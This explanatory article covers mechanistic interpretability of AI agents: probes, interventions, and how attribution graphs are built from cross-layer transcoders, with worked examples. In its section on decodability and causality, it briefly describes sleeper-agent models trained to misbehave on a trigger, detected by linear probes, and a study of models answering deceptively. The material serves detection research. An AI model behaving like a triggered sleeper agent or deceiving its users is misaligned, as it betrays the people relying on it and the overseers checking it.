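# Graphs and maps of the internal reasoning of AI agents

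## What does it mean to draw an AI agent's reasoning as a graph?

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points and the connections between them. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems often present their findings as graphs. The points stand for concepts, situations or steps of reasoning, and the connections show how one influences another or leads to the next. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a system's behaviour by its internal computations and not only by its inputs and outputs. The systems discussed here are agents, which choose actions in an environment over several steps. Examples include a program that plays a board game and a language model that operates a computer.

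An imaginary robot stands in a hall in front of a locked door. Its instruction is "open the door", and the key is on a table in the next room. The robot is controlled by a neural network that takes in camera images and the instruction, can write a few sentences of reasoning, and outputs the next movement. Nobody programmed the robot to fetch the key first. If it does, something in the network's computation makes it do so, and researchers draw graphs to find out what.

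### Inside the network

A neural network is a large function made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers (the weights), adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The neurons form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, vary from one input to the next.

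Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or small patches of an image, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step through layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

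$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer. Attention, the first addition, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much to take from each of the others and adds the resulting mixture to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. Since both parts only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything earlier parts have added. This makes transformers convenient to draw as graphs, because a researcher can split the stream into contributions and trace each to its origin, and a part in layer 2 can feed a part in layer 20 directly.

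A recurrent network instead processes its input one step at a time and passes a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If a recurrent network controlled the robot, its hidden state could retain the fact that the robot has picked up the key, even after the table has left the camera's view.

### Why neurons make poor nodes

If a neuron became active whenever a key was in view and at no other time, a researcher could draw it as a point labeled "key". Some neurons behave this way, but many do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a graph hard to interpret because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single edge between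 them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Olah and colleagues found what looks like a clear case in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal is spread across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

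In a toy example, two neurons represent three concepts, A, B and C. Each concept has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. A concept's reading is the projection of the activations onto its direction, with negative values counted as zero. If only A is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so A correctly reads 1 and the others read 0. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts if the concepts seldom occur together, but each neuron's value changes with more than one concept. With more neurons, there is room for far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

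For this reason researchers usually take features as their units. A feature is a unit or direction in a model's activations that responds to one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues also require a feature's activity to be causally relevant to how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. They stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, which polysemantic neurons do not prove. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that such neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

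### Four kinds of graph

A directed graph consists of nodes and of edges that run from one node to another. An edge may have a weight, a number for its strength, and a path is a chain of edges followed in their direction. The nodes and edges can represent anything. Whoever draws the graph decides what a node is, and four choices are common for AI agents.

| Kind of graph | Node | Edge | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
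| Computation graph | A feature or a component of the network | Influence of one on another during the computation | Activations and weights |
| Map decoded from activations | A place or object, or a step of a plan | Adjacency, or the next step of a route | Activations, with the true layout as labels |
| State-transition graph | A simplified state of the agent's world | An action and its result, with a probability | Records of behaviour over many runs |
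| Graph of written reasoning | A sentence or step in the text | Support or dependence between steps | The text that the model wrote |

Suppose the robot has just turned left, towards the room with the table. A computation graph of this decision would start from the inputs, including the word "door" and the image patches that show the doorway on the left, and end at the output "turn left". Between them there might be a feature for "locked" and a feature for "a key is needed", with positive edges leading to "turn left" and a negative edge from "locked" to "push the door". Information only flows forward within one pass through the network, so the graph contains no loops. A circuit is a part of the graph that carries out one identifiable function. Barez and colleagues distinguish research that looks for the components sufficient for a capability across a whole dataset from research that traces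 how features interact on a single input. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trace single inputs, using features from an auxiliary network called a transcoder.

A researcher makes a decoded map by letting the robot wander the building, recording its network's activations, and training a small classifier to predict from them where the robot is, where the key is and which rooms are adjacent. The map resembles a floor plan, and its paths are routes through the building. A variant decodes which rooms the robot will enter next. Neither version shows how the network computed this information or how it uses it.

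A state-transition graph can be built without access to the network. An observer reduces the robot's situation to a state made up of a few facts, such as which room it is in, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, and counts what the robot does in each state. The node "in the hall, no key" might have an edge to "at the table, no key" with probability 0.9, and an edge back to itself with probability 0.1 for when the robot only rattles the handle. Loops are normal because agents return to earlier states. Researchers call such a graph a policy graph when they build it to summarise an agent's behaviour. States can also come from inside the network. Work in the 1990s extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. Each automaton is a short list of states with a rule for which state comes next on each input. Barez and colleagues see this work as a forerunner of today's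 circuit research.

The last kind of graph is built from the text the robot writes. If the network writes "The door is locked. There is a key on the table. I need the key first, so I will go to the table", each sentence becomes a node, and edges run from the first two sentences to the third. A path through the graph is a line of argument. The graph doesn't use the network's activations, and the written argument may not be what caused the robot to act.

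The four graphs of one robot may conflict. The decoded map could be accurate to the centimetre while the state-transition graph shows a robot that follows the left-hand wall until it bumps into the table. Likewise, the computation graph could show that the word "door" alone was enough to trigger the turn, even if the written reasoning is flawless.

### Tolman's rats and the circuits programme

The idea of a map inside an agent is older than today's neural networks. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman published "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", which argued that a rat in a maze learns something like a map of its surroundings, not merely a chain of turns triggered by stimuli. A map would let the rat find a detour when its usual path is blocked, which a chain of turns would not. Psychologists and philosophers commonly read the article as a break with behaviourism, the school that explained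 behaviour by stimulus and response, and as the start of a psychology of internal representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the text by viewing it through later psychology. Citing Tolman therefore does little to settle what should count as a map inside a neural network.

Today's computation graphs owe most to the circuits programme that Olah and colleagues announced in 2020. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their best example was a set of neurons that detect curves. The weights from a simpler curve detector to a fuller one of the same orientation formed a curve, positive along the line and close to zero or slightly negative around it. Detectors of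 the opposite orientation inhibited the fuller one. The team then set the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

That rebuilding exercise set a high standard because it tested whether the drawn mechanism would perform the task. Much of the later work on agents does not include a test like this.

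### What a network contains and what it uses

The most common tool for reading information out of a network is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover a given piece of information from the network's activations. Belinkov (2021) defines it formally in *Probing Classifiers*. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $y$, and $f_l(x)$ denotes its activations at layer $l$. The researcher freezes $f$ and trains a second function $g$ to predict some property $z$ from $f_l(x)$. For the robot, $z$ might be the position of the key. If $g$ predicts well on examples outside its training data, the position is decodable from those activations.

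A probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. Belinkov reports that probes recover a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtracting that score from the real one. A probe may also learn a shortcut. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the example of a probe that reads the height of whichever object the instruction names. If that object was always the red mug in the probe's training data, the probe may have learned only to read the mug's height. Changing the instruction to ask for a blue bowl tests for this, because a sound probe must then report the bowl's height.

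A probe can pass these checks even if the robot doesn't use the key's position. The robot's activations may contain the position because the camera image does, and later steps of the computation may not depend on it. Belinkov explains that this problem arises because the researcher trains $g$ separately from $f$, so we can't learn from $g$'s score how $f$ reaches its output.

To find out, the researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing an internal activation to see whether later activations or outputs change as predicted. The researcher can set a feature to zero (ablation), add a vector to the residual stream (steering), or copy in activations from a run on another input (patching). In the robot's case, the researcher would edit the activations until the probe places the key in the room on the right while the camera still shows it on the left. If the robot now turns right,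 it was using that information, but if it still turns left, it was probably relying on something else.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how far the two can come apart. They trained a transformer to count black shapes in an image, up to ten, until it made no errors. Each shape occupies certain image tokens, and a separate summary token gathers the evidence for the final answer. They then patched activations from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one:

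- In the middle layers, patching the token of a shape that appears in both images changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count only poorly from such tokens.
- In the last layers, probes read the count from the shape tokens with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching them changed nothing.
- The summary token passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching it altered the answer only in the last ones.

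The pattern held over 20 pairs of images. The experiment used only one small network and artificial pictures, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the mismatch preliminary. But it is enough to show that a probe can find information where the network no longer uses it and can also fail to find information that the network is using.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap in a task where a model verifies factual statements either truthfully or deceptively. It separates the features a probe relies on into those the model's output is also sensitive to and those that matter only to the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the output far more often than ablating an equal number of probe-only features.

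The distinction matters most for claims about planning. If the robot's activations reveal that it will be at the door in twenty steps, that doesn't show it has a plan when there is only one corridor, because anything that represents the corridor also predicts where the robot will end up. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models that write stories, where decodable information about the future may reflect mere anticipation or may be useful for the current prediction.

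Interventions can also miss things. Networks often hold the same information in several places, so deleting one copy may have no effect even though the network uses the information. Huang and Chang note that a successful patch shows that an activation matters, but not what information it carries. For some purposes, decoding is enough. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Someone who only wants to detect triggered inputs can use such a probe without knowing what the model does with the signal.

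Some of the four kinds of graph are easier to test this way than others. A computation graph directly predicts the result of an intervention. If a strong positive edge runs from "a key is needed" to "turn left", suppressing the first feature should weaken the turn. Ameisen and colleagues rely on such experiments because their features come from a substitute for part of the model, and the substitute may reach the same answer in a different way. With a decoded map, one can edit the model's representation of the key's position and see whether the route changes. A state-transition graph built from behaviour has no node that corresponds to an activation, so the closest test is to move the real key and see whether the recorded probabilities still hold. For written reasoning, one can delete the sentence "I need the key first" and let the model continue from there. If the robot still walks to the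 table, the sentence was not necessary for that action.

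## How is an attribution graph built from a language model?

An attribution graph is a computation graph that shows how the tokens in a single prompt, and the features they activate in a language model, contribute to the model's next output token. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. They train a transcoder that breaks the model's MLP layers into features, use it to rewrite the computation on one prompt as a sum of contributions, and cut the result down to a size a person can study.

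The core calculation appeared earlier in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which traced contributions backwards through a transformer one step at a time, kept only the strongest paths at each length, and merged them into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues added transcoders that span several layers, nodes for whatever the transcoders miss, and a pruning rule based on the whole graph.

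### Replacing the MLP layers with features

Two features in different layers usually have nonlinear MLP layers between them. The effect of one input on an MLP layer's output depends on all the other inputs, so "feature A contributed 3 units to feature B" has no fixed meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding features, doesn't solve this problem because it only rewrites the activations at one point in the network as a mixture of features. A transcoder approximates the MLP layer itself, predicting the layer's output from its input using a few active features at a time. Each transcoder feature computes a single number from the input and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the output.

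A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature write to its own MLP layer's output and to those of all later layers. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes the feature activations at layer $\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the vector that the transcoder reads from the residual stream, and $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell$ is a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by $x^\ell$ gives that feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU sets the pre-activation to zero if it falls below a threshold that the feature has learned, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoder then reconstructs the MLP output $y^\ell$ from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

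$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features in layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model therefore has one encoder row but sixteen output vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

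The first term penalises poor reconstruction over all $L$ layers. The second penalises activity in each of the $N$ features per layer, and the constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set its strength and shape. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. The factor $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell \rVert$ is the length of all of feature $i$'s output vectors taken together. Without it, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors.

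Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average, and its error was about 21.7%.

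Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs than per-layer ones. In many transformers the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to use it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. In a comparison on an analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. But the shorter graph can omit steps the model actually takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

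Researchers are still experimenting with how many features to allow in each layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. With ten active features in every layer, the transcoder left 5–12% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then kept the total at 360 active features per token but let the number in each layer vary. The middle layers used a larger share, and the average unexplained variance fell only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. Their JumpReLU transcoder, trained with a different sparsity penalty from the one above, left 32.17% unexplained, and 41% of its features had stopped activating.

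### Fixing the model to one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer swapped for its transcoder reconstruction and the attention layers left unchanged. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow, so the replacement model often predicts a different next token from the original. A later section gives the figures.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. They run the original model once and record its activations. Then they make three changes:

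- At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. This error term is a constant vector.
- They freeze the attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token takes from the others, at the recorded values.
- They freeze the denominators of the normalisation steps, in which the model rescales its vectors, at the recorded values too.

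Each feature's threshold is the only remaining nonlinear step. The error terms make every activation and output score match the original model's, so this match is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with random weights would produce the same match, because the error terms would correct all of its errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

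### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- A feature node stands for one feature that is active at one token position. The same feature at two positions gives two nodes.
- A token embedding node stands for the vector that represents an input token before the first layer.
- An error node stands for the error term at one layer and position. It sends edges but receives none, because nothing in the graph accounts for it.
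- An output node stands for a candidate next token. Its value is the token's logit, the score that the model later converts into a probability.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source implementation of the method, adds the most likely next tokens to the graph until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

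$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's pre-activation would rise for each unit of source activation. No such number is stored in the model. It comes from multiplying together everything that lies between the two features:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

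The source sits in layer $\ell_s$ at token position $c_s$, and the target in layer $\ell_t$ at position $c_t$. The source writes a vector to each layer $\ell$ before the target's, and the matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ carries that vector to the target's layer and position. The target's encoder row then measures how much of it the target picks up. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, and the triangle means that all nonlinear parts are held fixed. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ equals a sum over all routes through the frozen model. At each layer, a route either stays at its position in the residual stream or moves to another position through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight and the head's own fixed matrix.

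For token embeddings and errors, the recorded vector takes the place of the activation and the decoder vectors. Since everything between the nodes is linear, a feature's pre-activation $h_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write as

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

One backward pass through the frozen model, starting from a target, gives all of that target's incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues point out that older methods that switched off each of $n$ active features separately needed $n$ forward passes. The number of backward passes still grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore computes incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

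The part of a virtual weight that comes from the direct path through the residual stream, without passing through attention, is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to use these constant weights to draw a single wiring diagram of the whole model, but they ran into interference. Because millions of features share one residual stream, almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games led to unrelated concepts. More connections made sense after the team weighted each one by how often its two features are active together, but this also raised the ranking of some connections whose actual weights were tiny. The weights were easiest to read when the team restricted the diagram to a narrow domain, two-digit addition.

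A graph of a single prompt avoids most of this interference because it contains only features that are active on that prompt, but it may not show how the model handles other prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe attribution graphs as execution traces. For example, a graph can show how the model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it computes $x + y$.

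### Pruning, and two scores for what is left

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. Ranking them is difficult because a feature with no direct edge to the output can still be essential to another feature that has one.

The method takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total arriving at the same target. Each node's incoming shares then add up to 1. Written as a matrix $\hat{A}$, with targets as rows and sources as columns, these shares are the direct influences. The product of two shares along a path of two edges gives the influence over that path, and the matrix $\hat{A}^2$ contains the sums of all such products. Adding up paths of every length gives

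$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph has no loops. The entry of $B$ that links a node to the output is the node's total influence, direct and indirect. If the graph has several output nodes, the method averages over them, weighted by their probabilities. On a sample of 20 prompts, total influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did.

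Pruning first ranks the nodes by total influence and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of it. It then ranks the remaining edges, multiplying each edge's share by the influence of its target, and keeps the top ones until they account for about 98%. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose both thresholds by hand. With these settings, the graph typically keeps a tenth of its nodes and about a five-hundredth of its edges, and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

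Measuring that loss requires a score. Two are in use, and both compare features with errors:

- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at token embeddings and not at error nodes. Every path, followed back far enough, starts at one or the other.
- The completeness score looks at each node's incoming edges and asks what share comes from features or tokens, not from errors. It averages these shares over all nodes that have incoming edges, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

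The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose a path leads from a token through three features to the output, and each of the four nodes after the token takes 10% of its input from errors. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This is one reason cross-layer transcoders, which have shorter paths, do well on replacement. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and per-layer transcoders scored 0.37, while their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78.

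After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the completeness score fell with the node threshold as follows:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is still a lot to read, and most published diagrams show far fewer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the best way to get a small graph is to balance transcoder sparsity with pruning. They recommend training the transcoder to have five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

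They also found that a replacement model can come closer to the original's outputs while its graphs get worse. When they trained a transcoder for GPT-2 further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's, the mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A high replacement score means only that features carry most of the influence in the graph, not that the original model works by the same steps.

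### A toy graph

This example and its numbers are invented. A tiny model has read two tokens, "locked" and "door", and its next token is "key". Three features are active: one for locked things, one for parts of buildings, and one that promotes the output "key". One error node feeds the third feature. For simplicity, every threshold is zero, so a feature's activation equals its pre-activation when the pre-activation is positive.

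| Source | Target | Activation × virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "locked" | Locked things | | 3.0 |
| Token "door" | Locked things | | 1.0 |
| Token "door" | Parts of buildings | | 2.0 |
| Locked things | Say "key" | 4 × 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Parts of buildings | Say "key" | 2 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error | Say "key" | | 0.5 |
| Say "key" | Output "key" | 4 × 1 | 4.0 |
| Locked things | Output "key" | 4 × 0.125 | 0.5 |
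| Parts of buildings | Output "key" | 2 × (−0.25) | −0.5 |

Each feature's activation is the sum of its incoming edges. "Locked things" receives 3 + 1 = 4, "parts of buildings" receives 2, and "say 'key'" receives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. The logit of "key" is 4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.

The influence calculation uses the absolute values of the edge weights. The edges into the output add up to 5, so "say 'key'" has a share of 4/5 = 0.8 and the other two features have 0.1 each. "Locked things" provides three quarters of the input to "say 'key'", so it has an indirect influence of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 in addition to its direct 0.1.

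| Node | Direct influence | Indirect influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "key" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Locked things | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Token "locked" | 0 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Token "door" | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Parts of buildings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The totals add up to 2.7. The first three nodes account for 75% of this and the first four for 89%, so the smallest set that reaches 80% is the first four. Pruning removes "parts of buildings" and the error node. The 98% threshold keeps all five edges between the remaining nodes. A 95% threshold would also remove the direct edge from "locked things" to the output, leaving a single chain from the two tokens to "key".

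Before pruning, the two tokens have a combined influence of 0.9 and the error has 0.1, so the replacement score is 0.90. The completeness score is 0.96. Pruning turns the feature "parts of buildings" into an error, and the token "door" loses the influence it had through that feature. The replacement score drops to 0.70 and the completeness score drops to 0.88.

The "parts of buildings" feature also shows a weakness of ranking by absolute values. It raises the logit by 0.5 through "say 'key'" and lowers it by 0.5 directly. Switching it off would leave the logit at 4, yet its influence is 0.2. If both effects were much larger and still cancelled, the feature would rank near the top without changing the output. Influence measures how much of the computation passes through a node, so the net effect has to be calculated from the signed edges.

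### The acronym DAG

The paper's worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG)". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

The pruned graph contains many features that do nearly the same job. For example, three features active on the word "Digital" respond to it in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt all that matters is that "digital" starts with a D. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features by hand into a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping with clustering, but no automatic method gave all the groups they needed. The supernodes, and therefore the simplicity of the final diagram, depend partly on the researcher's choices.

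With the supernodes in place, three paths lead to the output, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features promote features for putting its first letter in the right place in the acronym, such as "say D_" for "Digital" and "say _A" for "Analytics". These feed features for longer pieces, such as "say DA_", and a "say DAG" feature that promotes the output. Other features, which represent being inside an acronym and already having an N, also have positive edges to the output. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team guesses that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain.

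An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the team tested it by intervening on that model. In a method they call constrained patching, they changed the activations of all the features in one supernode, computed the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and held the outputs at those values. From the last layer of the range onwards, the original model ran normally, except that its attention patterns stayed frozen. Adding a feature's output vector at each layer as the model runs, instead of holding the outputs fixed, risks counting the feature twice, because its effect on one layer may already have caused part of what it writes to the next.

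In the acronym experiments, the team suppressed a supernode by setting each feature in it to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for that word's initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" hardly changed the output until the team set its one feature to negative five times the original value. The "say D_" supernode, by comparison, contains six features.

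Some of this agreement is built into the method. If the graph has an edge from A to B, then with frozen attention, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the edge weight came from the same linear calculation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is whether changing A also affects later steps, such as a C that B excites and the output that C promotes. For each supernode, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, which makes success more likely. The acronym experiments therefore support the order of the steps better than they support the size of any edge.

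Interventions can also distinguish a chain of steps from parallel routes. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one route from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" that promotes basketball and inhibits football. Removing the supernode on either route had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" but a much smaller effect on the other supernode. In a chain, removing the earlier supernode would also have turned off the later one.

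### Cost and tools

Training the transcoder takes more computation than any other step, but it has to be done only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate about 3,844 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features, trained on three times as much text. Much of the computation is in the decoder, since nearly every feature needs separate output vectors for many layers.

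Storage is also an obstacle, because training needs the activations of all layers. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a billion tokens of activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that compresses the activations. For a run on 300 million tokens with Llama-3.2-1B, compression reduced the storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4, and training took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s. The library also draws the graphs and searches for text that activates each feature. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both small models. Zhuo and colleagues have released the weights of their transcoder for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so others don't need to train one for that model.

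Anyone with a finished transcoder can draw graphs with circuit-tracer. Anthropic says Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by two of the original paper's authors. It computes and prunes the graph for a prompt, opens it in a browser for grouping and labelling, and runs interventions. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. To save memory, it keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. The May 2026 PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, which belongs to a copy of the project and not to the official repository, lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters. Many of the available sets are per-layer transcoders, so their graphs tend to have longer paths than those in the 2025 paper.

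Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models, lets users run circuit-tracer without installing it. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' report. In 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs from OpenMOSS that also trace how attention patterns arise, which the original method leaves out.

Researchers have extended the method beyond text. Yang and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text, and traced paths from parts of an image to the words of the answer. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does the same for FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains the activation of a single feature at one of these steps, not a whole image, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on one H100.

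## What should the nodes be, and who names them?

The acronym graph contained a node called "say DA_" because Ameisen and colleagues had trained a transcoder on the model and then named groups of the transcoder's features. A graph of the same prompt with attention heads as nodes would look different. Researchers choose the type of node before they draw the graph, and the choice affects how large the graph is, whether anyone can read it and how much extra training it takes.

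### Attention heads, then learned features

Early circuits in language models used parts of the architecture as nodes, namely whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described path patching, which tests the connections between such components by patching only the signal along a chosen path. That same year, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with ACDC (automated circuit discovery), an algorithm that repeatedly goes through the graph and removes edges that aren't needed for the task.

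These methods need no auxiliary network, but each node covers a lot of computation. One MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons. An edge from that layer to a later head shows only that something in the layer mattered.

Marks and colleagues used much finer units in their work on sparse feature circuits, where the nodes are features from sparse autoencoders, and the graphs grew as a result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) put these graphs at thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, though they were arguing for an alternative of their own. An autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so part of the computation ends up in error nodes that nobody can label.

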